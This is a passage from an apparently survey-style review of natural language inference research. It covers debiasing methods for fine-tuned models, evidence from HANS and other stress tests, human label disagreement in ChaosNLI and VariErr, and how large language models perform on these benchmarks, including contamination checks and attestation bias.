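Simple reweighting did best on HANS, but it uses only the weak model's probability for the right label. In another artificial test, the added token ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was right. The weak model therefore gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, so all pairs had similar weights. Reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product.

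Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs on HANS. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained each model five times. Product training raised the average HANS score from 61.1% (standard deviation 1.1 points) to 69.2% (2.6 points), but lowered accuracy on MNLI's matched test set by 1.6 points. *UNMASK* (2026), with three runs per method, reports a rise from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points after product training. These average gains are large, but a single run could differ from them by several points. RoBERTa-base gained only 3.5 points, from 74.5% to 78.0%.

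He and colleagues tried three weak models with BERT. The HANS columns give F1 scores for the answer "not entailed", which would be 0 for a model that never gave that answer.

| What the weak model sees | MNLI accuracy | HANS overlap | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak model | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Words of both sentences, unordered | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
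| Overlap, negation and length features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

F1 for the answer "entailed" rose too, so BERT did not simply switch from one answer to the other. The second row is puzzling because its weak model is not given the premise and so cannot detect overlap, yet it produced the largest gain on the overlap pairs. Training time may be part of the explanation. He and colleagues gave BERT eight passes through the data with the product and four without it, and Tu and colleagues and Bandel and colleagues found that longer training alone changes HANS scores.

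The method also helps on pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Using a hypothesis-only model as the weak model, Utama and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on the hard part of MNLI's matched test set from 76.8% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the whole matched development set fell from 84.3% to 83.5%.

Some loss of accuracy on MNLI is expected, since the shortcut works there. But the main model also trains little on pairs that the weak model solves, and Utama and colleagues found most of the lost accuracy on those pairs. When they added the weak model back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered and the HANS score fell to its old level.

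Deleting the solved pairs altogether is much worse. When He and colleagues removed every pair that their weak model with overlap features labelled correctly, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%. On HANS, its F1 for "entailed" dropped to 10 or less, because it had learned the opposite shortcut from the remaining training pairs.

### Keeping MNLI accuracy with confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues proposed *confidence regularisation*, which keeps every pair in use but asks for less certainty on pairs that the shortcut solves. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT model, on MNLI. A second BERT then learns to match the teacher's probabilities after a formula has flattened them. If *t*ₖ is the teacher's probability for label *k* and *β* is the weak model's probability for the right label, the new target is

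*s*ₖ = *t*ₖ^(1−*β*) / Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^(1−*β*).

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to the right label and 0.05 to each of the others. If *β* is 0.9, the targets become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If *β* is 0.05, they barely change, to 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. The right label still has the highest probability in both cases, so the model can learn from both pairs.

Over five runs, this method raised the average HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Nearly all of the gain was on subsequence and constituent pairs. On the hard part of MNLI, the method reached 78.3%, a smaller improvement than the product's.

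Part of the HANS gain does not come from identifying a shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the second model on the teacher's unaltered probabilities, without a weak model, it scored 64.4% on HANS, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 8 for the full method.

### Finding the shortcut automatically

All these versions need someone to guess the shortcut, though a rough guess can be enough. He and colleagues added a word naming a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and used a weak model that saw the whole hypothesis. When the word named the correct label in up to 90% of training pairs, models trained the ordinary way lost about 20 points on test pairs where the word was random, while those trained with the product method lost about five at most. If the word is right in every training pair, neither method can work, because no pair shows that the word is unreliable.

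Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, removed the need to identify a shortcut in advance. Their weak model is another copy of BERT, trained for three epochs on only 2,000 MNLI pairs. They reasoned that a model trained on so few examples learns mainly surface patterns. They trained ten such models, one of which failed to train. The other nine scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple overlap model could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar between pairs that could be solved from the hypothesis alone and those that could not.

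With this weak model, the product raised BERT's HANS score from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same gain as with a weak model built for overlap. But MNLI accuracy fell to 80.7%, probably because the weak model also solves many pairs legitimately. Gradually reducing the weak model's influence during training recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered the HANS score by 1.7 points.

Other researchers changed the source of the weak model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) makes no assumption about the weak model's design or about which shortcuts it will find. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, built the weak model from the main model's early layers and trained both at once. However, *Less is Better* (2022) cites a proof by Xiong and colleagues that the method can perform worse when the weak model's probabilities do not reflect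 how often it is right.

*UNMASK* describes a way to list shortcuts by name without human annotation. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short programmatic test for each. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label in MNLI. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier becomes less sure of the label that the pattern predicts. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included overlap, negation and hypothesis length, which researchers already knew about. The procedure can find only shortcuts that a simple program can express.

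### Whether gains carry to other tests

The evidence for a wider improvement is mixed. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, report better transfer to other entailment datasets after this kind of training. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularisation on four datasets, including SciTail, which is based on science questions. The last two columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

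| Test | Ordinary BERT | Weak model built for overlap | Weak model trained on 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Targeting overlap helped on two tests and hurt slightly on the other two, while the general weak model helped a little on all four. All of these changes are much smaller than the gain on HANS, and most are too small to mean much. The largest is on SICK, whose labels partly conflict with MNLI's.

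The stress test results are similar. BERT's F1 for entailment on the negation test was 2.4 after ordinary training. The three weak models that He and colleagues tried raised it to between 4.3 and 17.9, so BERT still failed to recognise most entailments. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa scored between 27% and 32% on the three rounds of ANLI after product training, still below chance.

Removing one shortcut can make some answers worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved this for a linear model in which valid evidence and shortcuts add up to a score, and a positive score gives the right answer. Suppose valid evidence contributes 1.0, word overlap 1.5 and negation words 1.0. If overlap misleads on a pair but the negation words point the right way, the score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, and the answer is right. Without the negation shortcut, the score is −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The score does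 improve in the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, from −1.5 to −0.5.

Alavi found the predicted effect in photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were both clues to the label. Training on images with altered backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. These experiments changed the training images instead of using a weak model, but the same could happen with product training if the weak model captures only one of several shortcuts.

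### Whether the shortcut remains inside the model

A model that does better on HANS might no longer represent word overlap, or it might still represent it but use it differently. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on another model's internal vectors. They trained the probe to predict from BERT's vector for a premise-hypothesis pair whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

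They measured how easily the probe could learn this by how much the vectors reduced the number of bits needed to transmit the answers. A compression of 1 means the vectors do not help, and higher values mean the information is easier to extract. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for accuracy.

| BERT's training | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs | Compression |
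|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary, on MNLI | 38.9% ± 18.8 | 3.2 |
| Product, weak model with overlap features | 65.3% ± 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 53.2% ± 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Form of reweighting, small BERT as weak model | 75.3% ± 4.8 | 4.8 |

Every method made overlap easier to extract, and stronger reweighting made it easier still. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. On SNLI, two of the methods improved HANS scores without making overlap easier to extract. On MNLI, negation words tended to be harder to extract from the vectors of the models that improved most on hard pairs.

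The probe shows that the information is present, not that BERT still treats overlap as a sign of entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. Product training may even encourage it, because the main model has to identify the pairs on which the weak model wrongly favours entailment and score entailment low enough to offset the error.

*UNMASK* includes a more direct attempt to remove shortcuts, using a technique called LEACE that erases chosen features from a model's vectors. This lowered BERT's MNLI score by about 15 points and did not effectively improve robustness. Erasing overlap and negation probably also destroys information that valid inference needs, since a model cannot compare two sentences without representing which words they share.

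## When people disagree about the label

A model that scores 90% on MNLI differs from the gold label on one pair in ten. Treating every difference as a failure of inference assumes that each pair has a single right label. When the corpus was built, all five labels matched for only 58% of the relabelled pairs. Five labels are too few to tell whether a dissenter was careless or had a defensible reading.

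### Fifty ratings per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They asked 50 workers to rate on a slider how likely each hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If raters agreed on the answer and only placed the slider imprecisely, their ratings for a pair would cluster around one point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, then compared how well the two predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Extra clusters usually improved the predictions, so the splits were not an accident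 of who rated the pair. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting has to be forceful.

Raters might disagree because isolated sentences leave out context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people either two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of this increase. But tiredness alone would not split the ratings into separate clusters, and the clusters were more distinct for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

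The new majority label matched the original for 79.0% of the SNLI pairs and 70.7% of the MNLI pairs. These figures probably overstate how much label disagreement affects test scores, because the pairs came from the training sets, where a single writer assigned most labels, and because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski obtained their three labels by dividing the slider into equal thirds.

### A hundred labels per pair

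Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per pair, each chosen from the usual three. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers development pairs for which exactly three of the five original labels matched the gold label. Workers had to pass a test on easy pairs, and the researchers blocked those who later did badly on easy pairs hidden among the others.

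| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with 100 new labels | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| New majority differs from the gold label | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Those changed pairs as a share of the full development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |

For some pairs, a large majority of the new workers rejected the gold label. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 workers chose neutral. Other pairs have no majority label. Workers split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

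Nie, Zhou and Bansal also had a second group of people label 200 pairs from each part, again collecting 100 labels per pair. The most common label was the same in both groups for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, so for some pairs even 100 labels are not enough to establish which answer is most popular.

### Accuracy falls as disagreement rises

Entropy measures how evenly people's labels are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose label *i*, then

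*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

It is 0 bits when everyone agrees, 1 bit when two labels split the votes equally, and 1.58 bits when all three do. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The gold label is neutral. Of the 100 new workers, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction, so

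*H* = 0.396 + 0.526 + 0.113 = 1.035 bits.

The SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI have an average entropy of 0.80. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original workers had agreed, the average was 0.31, which is about the entropy when five or six people in a hundred dissent.

When Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted the pairs by the entropy of their human labels, the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and other fine-tuned models fell from about 90% on the pairs with most agreement to about 50% on those with least. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because when people split almost evenly between two labels, even a model that rules out the third can only guess which one more people chose.

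More than half of RoBERTa-large's errors on the MNLI development set fall on ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs, the sixth of the set where only three of five workers had agreed. At 90% accuracy, the model makes about 980 errors on the whole set. About 520 of them are on these pairs, where it matched the gold label 67.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the other pairs is about 94%.

Disagreement among people explains some of RoBERTa's errors on these pairs but not all, because people agree with one another much more than RoBERTa agrees with them. The second group's majority matched the MNLI gold label on 66% of its pairs, about as often as RoBERTa did. But it matched the first group's majority on 86%, compared with 63.5% for RoBERTa.

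### Comparing a model's probabilities with people's labels

A model gives each label a probability, which researchers can compare with the shares of people who chose it. The usual measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions *p* and *q*,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

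JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*).

Nie, Zhou and Bansal report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their published figures fit a calculation with natural logarithms, in which the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83.

Suppose a model assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the pair about Liddy's campaign. The average of these and the human shares is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The two KL terms are 0.040 and 0.055. Half their sum is 0.048, and the square root of that is the distance, 0.22. The next table gives the distance for other invented answers to the same pair.

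| Who answers | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Distance from the 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Model leaning to entailment | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Model with no preference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Model almost sure of entailment | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Model almost sure of neutral | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

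A model that puts almost all its probability on the most popular label is as far from the distribution of the workers' labels as a model that gives every label equal probability. Fine-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability this way because their training rewards putting all of it on one label. ChaosNLI reports the following averages.

| | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
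| BERT-base | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| XLNet-large | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MNLI pairs, the probabilities from all three models were slightly further from the distribution of people's labels than equal probabilities for each label were. The more accurate models were no closer to that distribution than BERT-base.

Large language models do somewhat better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave a few solved examples to Llama and Mistral models that had only been pretrained, then compared the models' label probabilities with the spread of labels people chose. The models were closer to that spread than equal probabilities for every label were, and larger models were closer than smaller ones. All were still much further from it than the labels chosen by a second group of people.

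Having a model reason in writing before it answers mostly affects its top choice. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave each of seven open models the reasoning the others had written. On the MNLI pairs, the source of the reasoning explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how far the models' probabilities were from the human labels. Most of the variation in that distance depended on which model was answering. Reasoning usually brought the probabilities closer to people's labels, even though it lowered accuracy for five of the seven models.

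Pooling many models does not reproduce the spread of human opinion. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models each choose one label for 1,000 SNLI pairs and 1,000 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They measured error as the squared difference between the models' label shares and the human shares. For *m* randomly chosen people, this error has an expected value of *J*/*m*, where *J* is the expected error for one person. On MNLI, *J* is about 0.454 and the models' error was 0.197, so the panel matched the human shares about as well as 0.454/0.197 = 2.3 people would. On SNLI, it was equivalent to 3.75 people. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 people on MNLI and 4.0 on SNLI, because the models' errors are correlated.

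### Forty errors by a large language model

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, had labelled wrongly, and found some ambiguity in every one. In the pair about Liddy's campaign, for example, Llama gave the answer that 66 of 100 people preferred. In another, a speaker says that of course you could annex Cuba, but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Llama answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people, while the other 69 chose contradiction, the gold label.

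If the 40 were a random sample of Llama's errors, it would be unlikely that more than about 7% of all its errors were on unambiguous pairs. But Madaan and colleagues do not say how they chose the 40, and the examples they print come from ChaosNLI, whose pairs were already known to divide people. "Some ambiguity" is also a weak criterion, because it can include pairs where the model chose a defensible answer but not the best one, such as an answer favoured by 31 people in 100.

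The result does not carry over to smaller models. All 100 copies of BERT in the earlier experiment failed to label shaking one's head as a contradiction of nodding, although that label is hardly open to dispute.

### Telling disagreement from error

People also make mistakes, and label counts cannot distinguish these from unusual but valid readings. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs and write a reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The paper counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason.

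In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels. One chose contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that reason. The one who chose entailment also later rejected their own reason. Only neutral was left, because the premise gives no upper limit.

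| Label | Before the check | After the check | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 749 | 15% |

The check removed 129 labels as errors but left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so most of the variation remained. The result depends on four people, who may have changed their minds partly because they had read the others' reasons. Since these pairs were chosen because people disagreed about their labels, 15% is not an estimate of MNLI's overall error rate.

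A label's rarity is only a moderate guide to whether it is an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found 35 errors among the 100 labels in the set that had the least support from ChaosNLI's workers, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. The 100 labels whose reasons were accepted by the fewest other annotators included 47 errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same annotations statistically. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs, and their model puts the rise in probability at about 6% to 35%. They identified ambiguous pairs partly from the annotations themselves, so a strong link was expected. A more informative result is that annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs. They departed from the consensus because they read these pairs differently,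 and they still read them that way a month later. Sentence length and word overlap made almost no difference.

### Similar reasons, different labels

The written reasons show that some disagreements concern the rules of the task rather than the meaning of the sentences. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons in VariErr and a similar dataset into eight kinds, such as word meaning, background knowledge and "absence of mention". They found pairs where two annotators both noted that the premise does not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether one assumes that the premise would have mentioned it, which the same-event assumption does not settle.

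Annotators also had consistent preferences for particular labels. One of the four in VariErr chose neutral for nearly 60% of labels, and another did so for 44%. People can also choose the same label for different reasons, and *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the eight kinds, examines these cases. Agreeing on a label therefore doesn't guarantee that people understood the pair in the same way.

### How much of the gap disagreement explains

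Disagreement can explain much of the gap between 90% and 100% accuracy on MNLI, but little of the drop from MNLI to HANS. The three linguists who took HANS agreed with 97% of its labels, whereas RoBERTa-large, in Hu and colleagues' experiment, labelled only 55.5% of the non-entailed pairs correctly. Even the crowd workers labelled 77% of those pairs correctly.

Removing disputed pairs from both MNLI and HANS would widen the gap between RoBERTa's scores on them. Its MNLI score would rise to about 94%, while its HANS score would barely change. Its score on the stress test on numbers would also barely change, since people find those pairs trivial, though RoBERTa often gets them wrong.

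Disputes about labels matter more on SICK, where a low score may mean only that a model learned a different convention.

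## Large language models on the same tests

The fine-tuned models in the earlier experiments learned the task from SNLI or MNLI, and could also learn the clues in those corpora. A large language model, trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, can attempt the task from a user's written instructions without such fine-tuning. If it fails in the same way, SNLI and MNLI cannot be the only cause.

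Researchers have tested these models in three settings:

- With a prompt alone, the model receives an instruction and a pair to label.
- With examples in the prompt, it also receives a few solved pairs, but its weights do not change.
- With light fine-tuning, researchers train it on a small number of labelled pairs, usually changing only a small fraction of its weights.

The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no public scores on MNLI, HANS or ANLI. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that, among the papers for major model releases, only GPT-3's reported an NLI score, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, from November 2026, still describes such reports as scarce. The published results come from older or much smaller models, so they do not show the limits of the best current systems.

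### Prompts with and without examples

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first large language model to make progress on ANLI from examples in a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the smaller versions scored about 33%, the same as chance. On round 3, the largest version, with 175 billion weights, closed almost half the gap between chance and the best score at the time.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families, all of which had only been pretrained. The prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the researchers took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and round 3 of ANLI. One example raised scores considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The best models then scored 80% to 90%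 on some tests, with MNLI among the tests with the highest scores. No model scored above 70% on round 3 of ANLI.

Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens to see when the ability appears. With four examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS. The released Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which Meta trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored about 67% on MNLI in the same study. A small model can acquire some of this ability, but it seems to need much more text.

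Newer models do better with a prompt alone. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models on round 3 of ANLI. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | Prompt alone | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
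| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |

The second column slightly overstates the benefit of examples, because it gives the best of several prompts for each model. Even so, using a larger model from the same family helped more than adding examples. With a prompt alone, the three larger models scored well above the 44.4% accuracy that RoBERTa-large reached after training on all of ANLI. The difference of more than 15 points is too large to dismiss, even though accuracy and F1 are different measures and ANLI's writers had set out to fool RoBERTa.

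Small prompted models still score lower than fine-tuned ones on MNLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested five models with 0 to 15 examples.

| Model | Billions of weights | Best number of examples | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 1 | 68.9% |
| Mistral | 7 | 10 | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 15 | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 15 | 80.9% |

The paper's discussion gives 75.0% for Mistral, so that figure is uncertain. The best of the five is still about ten points below RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large.

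### What a few examples change

A handful of solved pairs cannot teach a model much about language, but they can show it how to use the labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* measured how far the mix of answers a model gave differed from the true mix of labels, using the total variation distance. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers with label *k* and *q*ₖ is the true share, then

TVD = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|.

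The distance is 0 when the shares match. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 0.667.

Llama 3.2 had a distance of 0.260 on MNLI with no examples and 0.607 after a single neutral example. A distance that large is possible only if one label makes up about 94% of the answers. Phi-4-mini also gave nearly every pair the same label with up to five examples, although it was one of the two best models with 15. A low score from a prompted model may therefore reflect a skewed choice of labels rather than a failure to understand the sentences.

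The same problem could affect HANS scores. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, which scored 52.3% on HANS with examples in its prompt, where chance is 50%. The researchers then multiplied the output of several attention heads by 1.5, which raised the score to 54.9%. These heads help process sentences in which a phrase is separated from its usual position. The paper does not report results for entailed and non-entailed pairs separately, but a change in how often the model answered "entailment" would not by itself raise the average if the model could not tell the two kinds apart. The gain therefore probably reflects some use of grammar for inference, though very little.

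### Hard pairs without training on SNLI

Another comparison uses Gururangan and colleagues' *hard* pairs, which a simple model could not label correctly from the hypothesis alone. If fine-tuned models do worse on these pairs only because they learned clues from SNLI, a model without that training should do no worse on them than on the *easy* pairs.

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw each premise, then gave the picture and the hypotheses to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on 276 easy and 285 hard pairs. Both GPT-4o and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model did considerably worse on the hard pairs. Ignatev and colleagues suggest that both models may rely on surface patterns in the hypothesis.

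GPT-4o had no training for this experiment, so its lower score on hard pairs may have another cause. More of the hard pairs have disputable labels, which would lower any model's score. Neutral pairs are also difficult to judge from a picture, because the image has to show details that the premise leaves open. In an earlier experiment with other SNLI pairs, Ignatev and colleagues took a majority vote over five pictures, and GPT-4o correctly labelled 96% of contradictions but only 37% of neutral pairs. The results therefore do not establish that GPT-4o uses the same clues as RoBERTa, and they suggest that some of RoBERTa's gap between easy and hard pairs comes from the pairs themselves.

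### Checking whether models had already seen the tests

SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI are all public, so their pairs may be in the text that developers use for pretraining. Madaan and colleagues checked this with the two models they had pretrained themselves. For each test pair, they measured the share of its tokens that belonged to any run of eight tokens also found in the pretraining text. They counted a pair as contaminated if this share was above a chosen threshold, and estimated the benefit as

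gain = accuracy on all pairs − accuracy on uncontaminated pairs.

If a model scored 80% overall and 77% on the uncontaminated pairs, the estimated gain would be three points.

The check found almost no overlap between HANS and the pretraining text. Many SNLI and MNLI pairs did overlap with it, but the estimated gain from this overlap was close to zero. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the overlap came mostly from premises, which the corpora took from public sources. Nearly every ANLI pair had some overlap, probably for the same reason. At the lowest threshold, ANLI showed an apparent gain, but so few pairs remained in the uncontaminated group that the researchers attribute it to chance.

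This is good evidence against large-scale copying in those two models, but weaker evidence about the released Llama and Mistral models, whose training text may differ. The method also misses paraphrases and can easily miss sentences of fewer than eight tokens, such as many of SNLI's hypotheses. Instruction training adds further uncertainty. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* notes that Llama's uneven results might reflect training on particular tasks or leaked test data, and that it is hard to tell which.

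### Accepting a hypothesis because it is familiar

Even a model that was never trained on an NLI corpus can judge a hypothesis without using the premise, because its pretraining data may have presented the hypothesis as true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this the *attestation bias* in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but a model may still answer "entailment" if its pretraining data presented the second statement as true.

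The models tested were LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Without examples in the prompt, they performed close to chance, so the main experiments included four solved examples with explanations. The test pairs came from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which both sentences name the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. One pair has the premise "India exports tons of rice" and the hypothesis "India exports rice".

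The experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. A hypothesis counted as familiar if the model called it true.
2. They replaced the relation in the premise with a random one that could apply to the same kinds of things. The new premise should then almost never entail the hypothesis.
3. They compared how often the model still answered "entailment" for familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses.

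This resembles Elazar and colleagues' method of swapping in random premises, but the names stay the same in both sentences. If a model wrongly accepted 20% of unfamiliar hypotheses and 40% of familiar ones, the ratio would be 2.0.

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on how common the wording is. A specific expression is usually rarer than a general one that it entails, as with "sprint" and "run". A model can therefore often get the direction of entailment right by predicting entailment when the hypothesis uses the more common wording. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse, and "contains" is more common than "consists chiefly of". The researchers estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words and phrases in books because the models' own training text was too large or not public.

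| Model | Increase in false "entailment" for familiar hypotheses | Increase when the hypothesis has the commoner wording |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

A few of the apparent errors were correct answers. When the researchers hand-checked the pairs with random premises, 9.6% were still true entailments and 3.8% were undecided. These pairs are unlikely to account for ratios as high as two.

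LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so their biases cannot come from later training on instructions or NLI data. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction, saying that a hypothesis-only model learns its clues from a labelled dataset, while the attestation bias comes from pretraining. The two can have similar effects on a test score because in both cases the model answers without using the premise. They can also overlap, as in Poliak and colleagues' results on SPR, where common knowledge about people and campaigns was enough to predict many labels.

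McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in both sentences with random names of the same type, so the rice pair became one about Sloterdijk exporting oatmeal cookies. The correct label stays the same because it depends only on the relation. The models did worse with common names than with rare ones, which suggests that familiar names prompt a model to recall facts irrelevant to the inference. When the correct label conflicted with the attestation bias, some models performed close to chance.

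### Later tests of familiarity and frequency

*Explicit Inductive Inference* describes a way to use the attestation bias instead of removing it. The model rewrites a pair into versions that state known facts, and its answers to these versions serve as extra evidence about the original. This may help when a relation holds for many people or places, but it does not make the model less dependent on facts it already knows.

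Training on NLI data can make the frequency bias worse. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that entailed hypotheses in several NLI datasets tend to use more common wording than their premises. Language models fine-tuned on such data relied on frequency more than before, and did poorly on pairs where frequency predicted the wrong label. The likely reason is that the frequency pattern learned in pretraining also predicts labels in the training pairs, so fine-tuning strengthens it.

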